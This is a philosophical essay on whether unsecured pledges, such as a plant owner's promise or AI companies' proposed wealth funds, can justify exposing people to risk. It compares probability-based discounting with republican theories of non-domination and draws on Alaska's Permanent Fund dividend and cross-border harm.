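The comparison also depends on why the firm might fail. An owner can sometimes put a plant into a company with few assets, or take out the profits until nothing is left for creditors, and courts can reverse only some of these transfers. If the 10 per cent chance of insolvency is a chance that the owner will empty the company, the residents still depend on her will, and their claim protects them much less than it seemed to. The example works as intended only if the risk comes from something she doesn't control, such as a fall in the price of the plant's product. Republicans should therefore ask who controls the risk of insolvency before they prefer a claim to a promise.

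### Freedom as a matter of probability

Carter and Kramer think republicans have misdescribed a concern about probability. *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (Carter 2007) starts from a narrow conception of freedom that Kramer shares, on which a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else has made it impossible. If a man's neighbour builds a three-metre wall that he cannot climb, he is unfree to enter the garden. He is free to enter if the wall is two metres high and he could get over it with a huge effort, or even if the neighbour opens a door in the wall and credibly threatens to kill him if he comes through.

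Masters often rule by threats, and Carter accounts for the effect of threats on freedom by counting combinations of actions. A bandit who says "Your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep her money and free to walk away, but not free to do both. Someone who can do any one of three things but can't combine them has three courses of action, while someone who can also combine them has seven. Carter then considers how likely other people are to prevent each combination. He thinks it would be very odd to call two people equally free, other things being equal, if one had a 99 per cent chance of being stopped from doing something and the other a 1 per cent chance. On his account, a person's overall freedom therefore depends on "expected preclusion", the sum of these possible preventions, each weighted by its probability.

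Take a resident who wants both to petition against a second chimney and to spend the $2,000 on her roof. Suppose the owner pays everyone who keeps quiet, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner will withhold the money from anyone who petitions. The resident is certain to be able to do either thing alone, but she has only a 70 per cent chance of being able to do both. Not having the money reduces her freedom in Carter's sense because other people would stop her from taking roof tiles she had not paid for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* makes this point about a man who tries to leave a shop with a jacket he cannot afford. The owner has therefore made the resident less free before doing anything to her, and her loss of freedom grows with the chance of a reprisal.

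Carter and Kramer conclude that people under arbitrary power are less free in the ordinary negative sense, because somebody is more likely to constrain them. Shnayderman's *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* (2012) explains why this holds even if the interference never comes. If an estimate of the probability is correct at a given time, it stays correct for that time whatever happens later. A slave whose master left him alone all year was still less free that year, because there was a real chance that the master would interfere.

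This gives discounters an objection to some promises that the owner keeps. If she had only a 40 per cent chance of paying when the plant opened, she exposed each resident to a $1,000 expected loss in return for a promise worth $800. Even if she later paid in full, the bargain was bad when she imposed it. But discounters cannot explain an objection to a promise that the owner was certain from the start to keep.

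Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson take a similar position in "Freedom from Fear" (2007). According to Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024), they hold that people are unfree in proportion to how likely actual interference is. They also think that wanting freedom from fear can be irrational when people's fears exceed what the evidence supports. On this view, a resident who lies awake over a promise with a 99.9 per cent chance of payment needs reassurance more than a contract, because the risk of non-payment lowers the promise's value by only $2.

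These arguments are all about the nature of freedom, so they bear less directly on pledges than they seem to. Carter writes in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008) that he and Kramer were disputing the meaning of freedom, not the policies that republicans recommend. They were also not asking when a benefit justifies a risk. Somebody could agree with them about freedom and still hold, on contractualist grounds, that nobody should impose a risk and then decide for herself whether to make up for it. But Carter and Kramer do help the case for discounting by explaining what is wrong with the kindly master solely in terms of what people can do and how likely others are to stop them. If that explanation is complete, the promise and the claim with equal chances of payment should be equally good.

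### Subjection to another person's will

Pettit replies that the critics have left out subjection itself. Laborde turns the example of the slave who pleases his master against them, arguing that if only the probability of interference mattered, he could free himself merely by lowering it. A resident could similarly raise the chance of payment from 90 to 95 per cent by praising the owner in the local newspaper. The promise would then be worth another $100 to her, so she would be better off under the simple formula, but Pettit would see her as no less subject to the owner than before.

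Carter has a fairly good answer. A resident who has to praise the owner to get the money can no longer both criticise the owner and collect it, so the resident has lost one combination of actions. Carter argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that people who can achieve their goals only by "bowing and scraping" to their masters have less negative freedom than people who can achieve the same goals unconditionally. The objection therefore succeeds against someone who discounts only the value of the payment, but not against someone who also counts what the resident had to give up for it.

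Carter's answer does not help with an owner who would pay even her loudest critic. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes his claim that people subject to domination are more likely to suffer constraints "as a matter of empirical fact". That is surely true of slaves in general, but it need not be true of everyone who depends on an owner's promise. A stubbornly honest owner might be more reliable than the local court, and Carter would then have to say that her promise gives residents at least as much freedom as an enforceable claim would. Republicans disagree, because they object to the owner's power itself.

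Pettit's point is perhaps strongest from the owner's side. A resident asks the owner whether she will pay, and she answers that there is a 90 per cent chance. That answer is honest and useful if the doubt is about her solvency, but strange if it is about her own will, because she is the one who will decide. The resident may have to estimate the owner's behaviour the way one estimates the chance of a flood, but the owner cannot take the same attitude when she has to justify the risk. It would be odd for her to deduct $200 for the chance that she will let the residents down and then cite the remaining $1,800 in her defence.

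Someone who discounts the pledge can reply that $1,800 is still the best estimate of what the residents will get, whoever does the calculation. That is correct, and a resident deciding whether to move away needs that estimate. But it doesn't settle whether the owner may rely on her own uncertain intentions to justify exposing people to danger.

Harbour argues in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) that Pettit's response to Carter and Kramer leads to a dilemma. One side is to concede that domination does not limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their best interests. If Pettit accepted this, residents who were happy to rely on a generous owner would count as free, and he could no longer use their loss of freedom to criticise her promise.

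### Where republicans can use probability

Laborde gives probability a limited place in republican theory. She defines domination as subjection to a "robustly empowered will". A will is robustly empowered when law and social norms allow a person to act towards someone else as he chooses, even if his preferences change. A slave owner has such power because other owners would help him and the courts would not punish him. Laborde calls this full domination and holds that it does not depend on how likely he is to be cruel. Like Gädeke, she denies that a mugger dominates anyone in a society with effective laws.

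Laborde describes a case between these, which she calls contingent domination. A police officer who wants to mistreat a young black man may or may not find colleagues who will cover for him, so it is uncertain whether the officer has the power to do it. Laborde thinks the young man is unfree in proportion to the probability that the officer has that power. She draws on Pettit's earlier view that republicans should apply probability to latent power, not to actual power.

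Her distinction becomes clearer if we split the chance of a refusal into two parts:

chance that the owner refuses = chance that she is able to refuse × chance that she refuses if able

Suppose that in one town the owner has only promised to pay the residents. She is certainly able to refuse, and there is a 10 per cent chance that she will. In another town, the residents have a legal claim to payment. The owner there would cheat them if she could, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the judge, an old friend of hers, would let her. The chance of non-payment is 10 per cent in both towns, so someone who only discounts for that chance would treat them alike. On Laborde's theory, how far an owner dominates the residents depends only on the chance that she is able to refuse, so the first owner dominates them more.

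| Reason for the 10 per cent doubt | Chance that the owner is able to refuse | Chance that she refuses if able | Value of the $2,000 to a discounter | Verdict on Laborde's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner may change her mind | 100% | 10% | $1,800 | Full domination |
| The court may not enforce the claim | 10% | 100% | $1,800 | Contingent domination, in proportion to the 10% |
| The firm may be insolvent | 0% | Does not arise | $1,800 | No domination through the payment |

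Laborde writes about minorities' and women's fear of police violence and sexual assault, and she explicitly sets aside domination by corporations, so applying her theory to a plant extends it beyond her subject. Her theory also concerns the power to interfere, so it covers the owner's money only insofar as the payment remedies the risk. Within those limits, it shows that republicans can reason about probabilities without adopting the discounting view. But it gives discounters little reason to abandon that view, since they can ask why the calculation should leave out the chance that the owner would refuse.

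Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have proposed a test that might answer them, originally to show that republican freedom is attainable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, we may ignore the possibility that someone will interfere if it would make no significant practical difference for everyone to learn that he isn't the type to do it. In a patriarchal society, news that a particular husband is benevolent might lead employers to offer his wife a job, so we can't ignore his power to interfere. By the same test, if the local bank would lend against the promised $2,000 once it learned that the owner was certain to pay, her power to refuse still matters.

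Critics say that this is still a matter of probability, because people change their behaviour on hearing such news only if the danger was already large enough to worry about. They seem to be right about the bank, which cares only about its chances of being repaid. Carter's Encyclopedia entry leaves open whether republicans have found a distinct concept of freedom, though he is not neutral on the question.

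### How a careful discounter would estimate *p*

So far we have treated *p* as known, but in practice somebody has to estimate it, and Laborde describes what philosophers of probability call the reference class problem. The chance that the police will mistreat someone looks very low if we count all citizens, and higher if we count young men from a minority in a deprived district. There is no obvious point at which to stop narrowing the group. With an AI company's pledge, we could look at how often companies, rich people or technology founders keep their charitable promises, and get a different figure each time. None of these groups has much experience of windfalls as large as the ones AI companies may receive, so their records are weak evidence of whether a founder who has always kept promises worth thousands would also give away billions.

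If the evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.3 to 0.9 that the plant's owner will keep her promise, the promise is worth between $600 and $1,800, and the discounter cannot tell whether it covers the expected loss. The discounter could use the midpoint, $1,200, but the residents may fairly ask for a more cautious estimate because they will bear the loss if it is too high. The risk of insolvency is usually easier to judge. Lenders study it for a living, and if the firm has issued bonds, their price reflects an estimate of it. So even a discounter who does not care about domination may prefer the claim to the promise, because she can trust the 90 per cent more.

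A discounter must also decide whose estimate to use. Laborde would start with the people who live with a risk, because they often know things that are missing from official figures, but she requires them to support their beliefs with evidence that is not false and that they could share with others. She is thinking of groups whose testimony the rest of society tends to ignore. The plant's neighbours may remember promises that everyone else has forgotten. But the owner knows far more than they do about her own finances and intentions, and a discounter could reasonably insist that she disclose them before anyone relies on a favourable figure.

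Unlike the chance of rain, *p* is partly under the owner's control. She can raise it by signing a contract, so her refusal to sign is evidence that she is less likely to pay. Suppose that of every 100 owners who promise $2,000, 80 are certain to pay and the other 20 each have a 50 per cent chance of paying. The average chance of payment is 90 per cent, so a promise is worth $1,800. The residents then ask for a contract, and 72 of the reliable owners sign but none of the unreliable ones do. Of the 28 who refuse, 8 are certain to pay and 10 of the other 20 can be expected to. The average chance of payment among those who refuse is therefore about 64 per cent, and a promise from one of them is worth about $1,290.

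These numbers are invented, and the drop would be smaller if reliable owners often had good reasons to refuse, but the calculation lets a discounter criticise a company for keeping its options open without mentioning domination. The discounter would also consider when the owner most needs the residents' goodwill. If the owner needs it to open the plant but not to run it, her promise may be sincere in the first year and much less reliable in the fifth.

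An owner might try to make up for a low *p* by promising more. A 10 per cent chance of $20,000 has the same expected value as a certain $2,000. But *p* falls as *B* rises, because a larger promise costs more to keep. Someone who discounted a huge promise using the owner's record of keeping small ones would probably overestimate its value.

### When an accident stops the payment

Another weakness of the simple formula is that the owner may be least able to pay when the residents most need the money. Suppose the danger at the plant is a single explosion that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost every resident $1,000,000 and bankrupt the owner. She has a 95% chance of keeping her promise of $2,000 if there is no explosion, and no chance if there is one.

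Her overall chance of paying is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.949. The promise is therefore worth about $1,898 to each resident, well above the expected loss of $1,000. If the explosion made no difference to her chance of paying, the promise would be worth $1,900, so the correlation between the harm and the default lowers its value by less than $2. The reduction is small because explosions are rare and because $2,000 would cover only 0.2% of a $1,000,000 loss anyway.

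The result is very different if the owner instead promises each resident $2,000,000 in compensation for an explosion. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000, so this promise would also be worth $2,000 if she were certain to keep it. But it is worth nothing, because an explosion would leave her unable to pay. Residents who judged her by her conduct in ordinary years would put *p* at 0.95 and wrongly value the promise at $1,900.

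To avoid this mistake, a discounter needs a separate probability for each outcome. If *q* is the chance of an accident, the pledge is worth

*q* × *p*(accident) × *B*(accident) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(no accident) × *B*(no accident).

For the promise of $2,000 to everyone, the first half is zero and the second is $1,898. For the promise to compensate victims, both halves are zero. If a payment after an accident would do people more good than the same sum in an ordinary year, the discounter can give it a higher value in the first half.

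This correlation is a problem for republicans too, because a contract would not remove it. A resident with an enforceable right to $2,000,000 from a bankrupt owner could sue but would collect nothing. She might be much better off with an insurance policy that the owner paid for but could cancel at any time. If the owner had a 5 per cent chance of cancelling it, and the insurer would survive the explosion, the policy would be worth $1,900 and the contract nothing. A discounter would advise her to take the policy, and a republican could hardly recommend the contract instead, although he would want to stop the owner from cancelling the policy.

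Anthropic's fund holds Anthropic's own shares, so the harm that people expect the fund to address may also change its value. If the public blamed the company for a disaster, the shares might be worth very little afterward. But if AI replaced large numbers of workers, the companies that supplied it would probably become more valuable, and the fund could have the most to give just when those workers needed help. The higher value would also make the money more tempting to keep, so *p* might fall while *B* rose.

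### The disagreement that remains

Someone who discounts pledges with all this in mind will make much the same demands as a republican in many real cases. She will want dates and binding terms, and often someone other than the company to hold the money. Her reasons, though, will be about the size and likelihood of the payment.

The discounter and the republican still disagree about the promise and the claim when each has a 90 per cent chance of payment, even if the estimate is sound, the chance is the same whether or not there is an accident, and nobody has to stay quiet to receive the money. The discounter has no remaining objection to the promise. The republican objects because the owner still decides whether to pay, and would object even if the owner were certain to decide in the residents' favour.

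The two would choose differently if the claim's chance of payment were 89 per cent. The claim would then be worth $1,780, $20 less than the promise, so a discounter would have to take the promise. Many people would probably give up the $20 to avoid waiting on the owner's decision. Some would do so because they agree with Pettit, but others might just doubt that anyone can predict another person's will to the nearest percentage point.

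## Does a legal entitlement end dependence or move it to the state?

A resident who chooses an enforceable claim over the owner's promise no longer has to wait for the owner to decide. But she must rely on a judge to rule in her favour, on officials to collect the money and on legislators to leave the law alone. If it is wrong for her to depend on the owner's will, republicans have to explain why it is any better to depend on the will of judges, officials and legislators.

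### What makes a benefit secure

Pettit holds that people are secure in a choice when the law permits it, protects them from anyone who would interfere, and lets them take offenders to court, though some people also need resources. He compares the law's protection to antibodies, which make a person immune whether or not she knows she has them. Likewise, an ordinance that obliges the owner to pay would protect a resident who had never heard of it.

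Law matters less if, as Kolodny believes, the real complaint is about inferior rank. Pettit illustrates this with Torvald and Nora from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's theory, Torvald could end Nora's subordination by being entirely well disposed towards her and regretting his power. On Pettit's own theory, she would still need different laws.

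The republican idea of security suggests four conditions for a secure benefit. The benefit must be defined clearly enough for people to tell whether the provider has delivered it. Those entitled to it must be able to claim it themselves. The provider must be unable to revoke it at will. And those entitled to it must have some way to contest the decisions of whoever enforces it.

An ordinance that told the owner to "contribute fairly to the town" would give a court little to enforce, though one that required a share of profits would be as definite as one that set a fixed sum. If only the mayor could sue over a missed payment, the residents would depend on the mayor. Pettit's standard requires that holders be able to contest enforcement, which Lovett's would not.

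Pettit also thinks the state should provide for people whom nobody has wronged. One of his examples is people whose hard-earned skills a new technology has made redundant. They have a complaint against the state if it fails to help them. So a worker who loses her job to AI may be entitled to support without showing that an AI company dominated her. This argument for an entitlement is simpler than the one with four premises, but it does not settle whether the company should pay or whether it was justified in putting her job at risk.

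### Dominium and imperium

Republicans call domination by private people and organisations *dominium*, and domination by the state *imperium*. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) explains that the state protects people from dominium by enforcing the law, but the power it needs to do this exposes them to imperium. A council powerful enough to make the plant's owner pay could also keep the payments for its own budget, or deny them to residents who had annoyed it.

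Pettit thinks citizens have to restrain three powers of the state. A state with corralling power can keep people inside its borders, and a constitutional right to leave removes most of that power. A state with discriminatory power can treat like cases differently, for example by paying everybody near the plant except the people on one street. Pettit relies on general laws and independent judges to prevent this. Even a state that treats everyone alike may have discretionary power, which lets it choose its laws as it pleases. It could, for example, halve every resident's payment. Pettit relies on elections to restrain this power, and on people's freedom to contest the government's decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

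None of this lets a citizen veto a law she dislikes, so Pettit needs another way to tell whether the state dominates her. He proposes a tough-luck test. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near her home. If citizens share control of the government equally enough, and constrain it firmly enough, she has good reason to see the decision as bad luck rather than a sign that officials are hostile or indifferent to her. The system can pass the test even if she is furious and some officials dislike her, as long as its proper operation would have led to the same decision.

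This is the republican answer to the question about judges and legislators. If the council cuts every resident's payment after a public debate to pay for a new school roof, the residents may have had tough luck, whereas they have been at the mercy of the plant's owner if she cuts it to buy a boat.

### The regress objection

A constitution restrains a government only if somebody makes the government respect it. Judges can do this, but they are officials too, and a determined government can ignore or replace them. Pettit ultimately relies on the people, who restrain the government by being ready to resist it. Simpson argues that this cannot work, because people strong enough to restrain a state are also strong enough to dominate one another.

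Simpson starts with three masters and a slave. No master can interfere with the slave alone, but any two can together. If one master wants to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave is plainly at the mercy of the kind ones, since either could change her mind and join in. Simpson thinks the masters still dominate the slave if all three are kind, because the slave would still be wise to stay in their favour and has no protection except their goodwill.

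In Simpson's more realistic version, a Dalit (a member of the group once called "untouchable") draws water from a communal well in rural India. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker, but not several. If every villager has sincerely rejected the caste system, he draws his water without worrying about danger. But only the villagers' beliefs have changed, and Pettit denies that a change of heart in the powerful can make anyone free.

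Republicans therefore face a dilemma. If people have power merely because they could join forces, some potential group of neighbours always dominates each of us. If they have no such power, citizens cannot restrain the state, which then dominates everyone.

Simpson considers the reply that only a single will can dominate. He borrows Pettit's example of holidaymakers on a beach who could form a chain to rescue a swimmer. None of them could save him alone, and they have not formed the chain yet, but it would be odd to answer "no" if someone shouted, "Can we save him?" A revolution is similar, because no individual can carry one out alone. If republicans accept that citizens have this power over a government, Simpson thinks they have to accept that masters or villagers can have it over one person.

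In a related objection, Kolodny doubts that the people could be strong enough to restrain the state without also dominating each citizen. The people could stop restraining the state and let its officials attack a citizen, without attacking anyone themselves.

### Pettit's reply

Daniel Guillery's *Domination and Enforcement* summarises Lovett and Pettit's 2019 reply to Simpson. They argue that, as with Lovett's latent teams, unorganised people have power over someone only if, once they wished to interfere, each would know that the others shared the wish and know of some way to act on it. Neighbours often lack this knowledge, but citizens of a democracy with a tradition of protest may have it when a government turns abusive, because anyone who protests can expect support.

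In the 2026 paper, Pettit develops this by distinguishing two kinds of collective. A plan-making body, such as a local council, can work out what to do in new situations. A plan-taking team has only ready-made plans, like life-savers who have a drill for each kind of emergency. Pettit thinks the people of a democracy are a plan-taking team. They have plans for electing representatives, challenging officials in court and protesting, but none for persecuting a neighbour. Drivers likewise avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but this does not give them the power to attack cyclists together.

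He answers Kolodny in the same way. Having a plan to restrain the state doesn't mean having a plan to stop restraining it, just as drivers who follow the rules don't have a joint plan to abandon them.

The reply works well against the suggestion that every possible mob dominates everyone. It is less convincing against Kolodny, because citizens can stop protecting someone without coordinating, if each loses interest separately. Pettit could rightly say that this would not make the people that person's master, but it would leave them facing a state that nobody restrained.

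Guillery also objects that people who are ready to resist abuses have to decide what counts as an abuse. If they came to believe that good government allowed the mistreatment of a minority, they could use the same networks and strategies to support that mistreatment. He adds that one or two people cannot restrain a state by themselves. If the state singled them out, their safety would depend on whether many other citizens were willing to help.

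Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025) defends republicans against Kolodny by adopting Gädeke's theory. If domination requires a lasting inequality of power, the mere possibility that others will gang up on a person does not qualify. Guillery explores a similar idea, that dependence is troubling only when it is one-sided. A citizen who depends on her neighbours not to combine against her is their equal if each of them depends on her in the same way. This exempts most citizens from Simpson's conclusion, but it helps a permanent minority less, because its members can expect to lose every time.

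Simpson concludes that free people have to rely on one another's civic virtue. If he is right, republicans could not object to discretionary benefits, such as those the plant owner promises, simply because they depend on goodwill, since a court's judgment ultimately depends on goodwill too.

They could still point to how each kind of power works. The owner can cancel the payment alone, quickly and in private. A resident loses her legal claim only if legislators change the law or judges and officials ignore it, and they would normally have to give reasons in public. A sceptic may reply that these obstacles only make a refusal less likely, which would restart the dispute over probability. But a resident's vote also gives her a share in choosing the people who decide, however slightly it changes the odds of a refusal.

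### Is security possible without a state?

Pettit believes that even a society of morally perfect people would need a state, because its weaker members would otherwise depend on the rich and powerful remaining good. Guillery agrees instead with James Madison that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Guillery argues that citizens can restrain a state only with one another's help, and that people in an ideal stateless society could also help one another against a powerful person or group, and could plan to do so in advance. If mutual help is enough to stop a state from dominating people, it should be enough to stop anyone else.

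Guillery uses "enforcement" narrowly, to mean making sure people comply whether or not they want to. A stateless society could have elaborate rules and institutions that everybody followed voluntarily. It could even have some enforcement, provided nobody claimed an exclusive right to it. He does not conclude that we should dismantle the state, because actual people may need one to protect them. But he regards that need as an unfortunate fact about our circumstances, not as part of what freedom means.

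The owner of the plant is no angel, so she cannot use this argument to refuse a contract. But the argument does affect what should count as security. Suppose the plant's workers have agreed to stop work whenever the owner misses a payment to the residents, and everybody knows they would. The residents may then be safer than with a claim in a slow or corrupt court. They would depend on the workers, so they would need some influence over the workers' decisions, perhaps through a joint committee. A republican could accept this arrangement if the residents had enough influence, even if no official were involved.

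### The Alaska Permanent Fund dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017), the state supreme court's opinion on a governor's decision to cut the dividend, describes how it works. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least 25 per cent of the state's royalties and certain other mineral revenues into a permanent fund. The state may invest the principal but cannot spend it without another amendment. The statutory formula for the dividend takes 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and divides half of that among eligible residents.

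Alaska's dividend looked like a secured entitlement. A formula set the amount, and each eligible resident could apply for her own share. The United States Supreme Court had also struck down the legislature's first plan, passed in 1980, which would have paid people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The Court ruled that the plan violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In Pettit's terms, the ruling removed a discriminatory power.

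In May 2016 the legislature followed the formula and approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. In June Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to reduce this to $695.65 million. Legislators could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority, but did not vote to do so when they met in July. Each eligible resident received $1,022 instead of the about $2,000 the formula would have provided.

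State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the statute transferred the money automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, and Wielechowski said he was "bitterly disappointed" (Anchorage Daily News, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto*, 2017). The state's attorney general welcomed the clarity as the state tried to resolve its fiscal crisis (Alaska Department of Law, *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto*, 2017).

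The court based its decision on a clause in Alaska's constitution that forbids lawmakers to dedicate revenue to a special purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund, but the court held that the exemption did not cover income coming out of it. The dividend therefore had to compete with other state programmes for funding every year, and the governor could reduce it "despite a seemingly mandatory statute".

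The court found that the constitution had never given Alaskans a right to the dividend. The legislature had voted for the transfer every year since 1982, and in a 1994 case the court had described the transfer as automatic. For more than three decades, Alaskans had received a payment that their government could cut, and many of them had no reason to notice. In early 2016, someone judging the dividend by its record would have been very confident that it was reliable.

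Alaska's legislators now negotiate the size of the dividend each year. In April 2026 the House considered a dividend of about $3,800, which would have required nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. Three Republicans joined the majority to reject it, and the House chose about $1,500 instead, according to the Juneau broadcaster KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). Senate leaders wanted $1,000. One of them, Bert Stedman, said the state's schools were "literally falling apart" and asked whether people would prefer a school or a large cheque, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026).

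In May the Alaska Senate approved a $1,000 dividend and a $150 energy rebate. The governor could still veto items but not increase them, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026), so the amount could only fall once the legislature had finished. The final amounts were $1,000 and a $200 energy payment, due to nearly 600,000 people from 1 October, according to the governor's office notice *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

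The dividend does not meet the four conditions, because a resident can claim the sum that lawmakers approve but cannot make them approve one. Still, her position differs from that of the plant's neighbours, because she can vote against the people who cut her dividend, the cut applies to everyone, and the money may go to her children's school. The Senate's president has said that the services the fund pays for are also a dividend. On Pettit's test, she has some reason to see a small dividend as tough luck.

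A poor Alaskan has less reason to see a cut to her dividend as bad luck. Economists told KTOO that dividend cuts are like a regressive tax and hurt people on low incomes the most. The state could instead raise money through an income tax, and richer residents would normally pay more of it. If richer residents regularly get their way when legislators choose between dividend cuts and an income tax, Alaskans do not share control of the decision equally, and poorer residents could reasonably doubt that they were merely unlucky.

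A republican can also argue for leaving the amount open. Alaska's constitution bans dedicated revenue because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to remain responsible for what the state spends. Voters could amend the constitution again to guarantee the dividend. Each resident's payment would then be more secure, but later majorities would have less control over public money. Residents have every reason to want limits on a company that provides their benefits, but limits on a government they control also restrict what they can decide themselves.

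### Three proposals from 2026

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an April 2026 paper and has reportedly offered up to 5 per cent of its equity. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make companies pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares. All three are still proposals, so nobody can yet claim anything under them.

| Scheme | Is the benefit determinate? | Who can claim it? | Who can withdraw it? |
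|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska dividend | Only after lawmakers set the year's amount | Each eligible resident | The legislature, or the governor by veto, before the amount is final |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not until a law sets the terms | Nobody yet | OpenAI can drop its support, and Congress can decline to act |
| OpenAI's reported equity offer | No, because 5 per cent is only a maximum | Nobody yet | OpenAI, until it transfers the shares |
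| Sanders's bill | The tax rate is, but a person's benefit depends on the rules for paying out | Nobody yet | Congress, by rejecting the bill or later repealing it |

OpenAI's paper does not commit the company or Congress to anything. A gift of 1 per cent would satisfy an offer of "up to" 5 per cent. But if OpenAI did transfer shares to a public body, it would give up more control than Anthropic has by putting shares in an LLC that Anthropic owns. The public would then depend on what the government did with the shares, though OpenAI would still run the business that gave them their value.

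A tax does most to end the company's discretion, because the company has to pay it. But the tax alone would not give any citizen a claim. If Congress put the shares in a fund and left each year's payment to a later vote, Americans would be in much the same position as Alaskans. A one-time tax would also miss companies founded later.

Congress could make a dividend more automatic than Alaska's, because the federal constitution has no general ban on dedicated revenue. Social Security, the federal pension programme, pays beneficiaries without a new vote each year. But Congress can change the formula, and the Supreme Court held in 1960 that workers do not have an accrued property right to future benefits. A pensioner can sue for the benefits she is owed under current law, but she has to rely on politics to stop Congress from reducing them.

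Shares also differ from cash because they may carry votes. Voting shares would give the public body some say over the risks the company takes, which a secured payment alone does not provide, and half the votes could give it a great deal. However, a government that needed the share price to stay high might be less willing to restrict the company. Alaska's legislators have a similar conflict over oil. They began 2026 expecting a $500 million deficit, which disappeared when the war with Iran raised oil prices. Lyman Hoffman, the senator who drafted the budget, acknowledged that the same prices were causing hardship for Alaskans.

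### Exposed people in other countries

Alaska pays people who have been residents for the whole qualifying year, and people in other states don't complain of being left out. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed the permanent fund, said that the revenue from Alaska's natural resources belonged to present and future Alaskans. A national AI fund could likewise pay only the nation's own people, but AI companies' activities may endanger people everywhere.

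Suppose the plant stands beside a river that forms a national border. Five thousand people live on each bank, and each faces the same 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000,000. The plant's country passes a law giving each resident of its own bank an enforceable $2,000. People on the far bank still bear an average loss of $1,000 and have no claim to payment. The law may even make their position worse, because residents of the near bank used to share their complaint but now, if the payments rise with production, have a reason to vote for a second chimney.

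People on the far bank cannot put their exclusion down to tough luck in Pettit's sense, because they have no share in controlling the government that made the decision. If it later includes them in the scheme, it will do so out of goodwill, and it can exclude them again without losing any votes. This foreign government could restrain the owner but has chosen not to, so they are now in its power as well as hers.

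Pettit's 2026 paper is mainly about a state's own citizens. In a footnote on immigration, he denies that a state straightforwardly dominates outsiders by refusing them entry, because it is not imposing its laws on them. He allows that republicans may have other grounds for demanding that certain states admit people. A government could similarly defend excluding foreigners from a dividend from its own oil. The defence is weaker if the government also licenses the plant that endangers those foreigners, because it then helps to create the risk and decides who gets the remedy. Icardi's argument may also help the foreigners. She thinks Gädeke's theory can recognise the complaints of people disempowered by a social structure, even when they cannot identify any individual as their superior.

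The paying country could let people on the far bank claim the $2,000 in its courts. They could then claim a fixed benefit themselves, but they would have no vote if the paying country's legislature repealed the law. A treaty would protect them better, because their own government could object to the repeal. Their government could also tax the company's local sales and pay them from the proceeds. This would need less cooperation from abroad, but it would raise very little in a country that bears the risk and buys few of the company's products.

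A case similar to the river example arose in the early twentieth century, when fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged land across the border in Washington State. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and by 1941 a tribunal had ordered Canada to pay for some of the damage and set controls on the smelter's emissions. The landowners gained some protection from the risk as well as money for the harm. But they could not bring the case themselves, so they depended on the United States government to do so. People in a country with less influence over its neighbour might never have got a tribunal.

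## Can a large unsecured benefit outweigh the dependence it brings?

People who live across a border from the plant may never get an enforceable claim, whatever the owner promises them. If only secured entitlements can help to justify a risk, the owner's case is no better when she promises them $2,000,000 than when she promises $2,000. This conclusion depends on unsecured benefits counting for nothing, and people who agree that dependence is bad can still reject that.

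On the strict view, an unsecured benefit counts for nothing. On the discounting view, it counts at its full discounted value. Between these is a middle view, on which it counts at its discounted value less a charge for dependence. Someone who holds the middle view agrees with republicans that being at the owner's mercy is a real loss, but thinks that a large enough payment can outweigh it. (Critics who treat dependence as a separate wrong make no such deduction, so for this purpose they side with the discounters.)

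### Goal or constraint?

Suppose a town council could free a hundred tenants from their landlords' threats, but only by giving a housing inspector unchecked power over ten other households. If non-domination is a goal, the council should seek as much of it as possible, and may give the inspector this power if that reduces domination overall. If non-domination is a constraint, the council may not give the inspector this power, however many tenants would benefit.

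Pettit treats non-domination as a goal. *Freedom as non-domination* (McBride, 2015) describes Pettit's theory as a form of consequentialism, which judges actions and institutions by their results. On this theory, the state's task is to promote non-domination. McBride suggests that republicans who want a broader theory of equality may do better to detach the ideal from consequentialism.

A goal of this kind allows the council to trade some people's freedom for other people's, but it doesn't allow anyone to trade freedom for money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans regard political liberty as the paramount value, which might suggest that no payment could make up for losing it. But Pettit has called non-domination an "ecumenical" ideal, one that leaves room for other values. He also allows, in the 2026 paper, that domination is less serious when it leaves people's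 basic liberties intact.

The payment can also free people from domination by others. A resident who receives the $2,000 may use it to leave a flat whose landlord bullies her, or to pay off a lender who has power over her. If the aim is to reduce domination, the payment deserves some credit for that, even though the owner could have withheld it. The strict view is therefore hard to reconcile with Pettit's framework.

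The republican objection seems to fit better with a constraint, but a constraint supports a slightly different claim. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient may cure him, and the cure is worth as much to him as it would have been with his consent, but it doesn't entitle her to operate. Similarly, a republican could admit that the owner's promise is worth $1,800 to each resident and still deny that she may expose them to danger on those terms.

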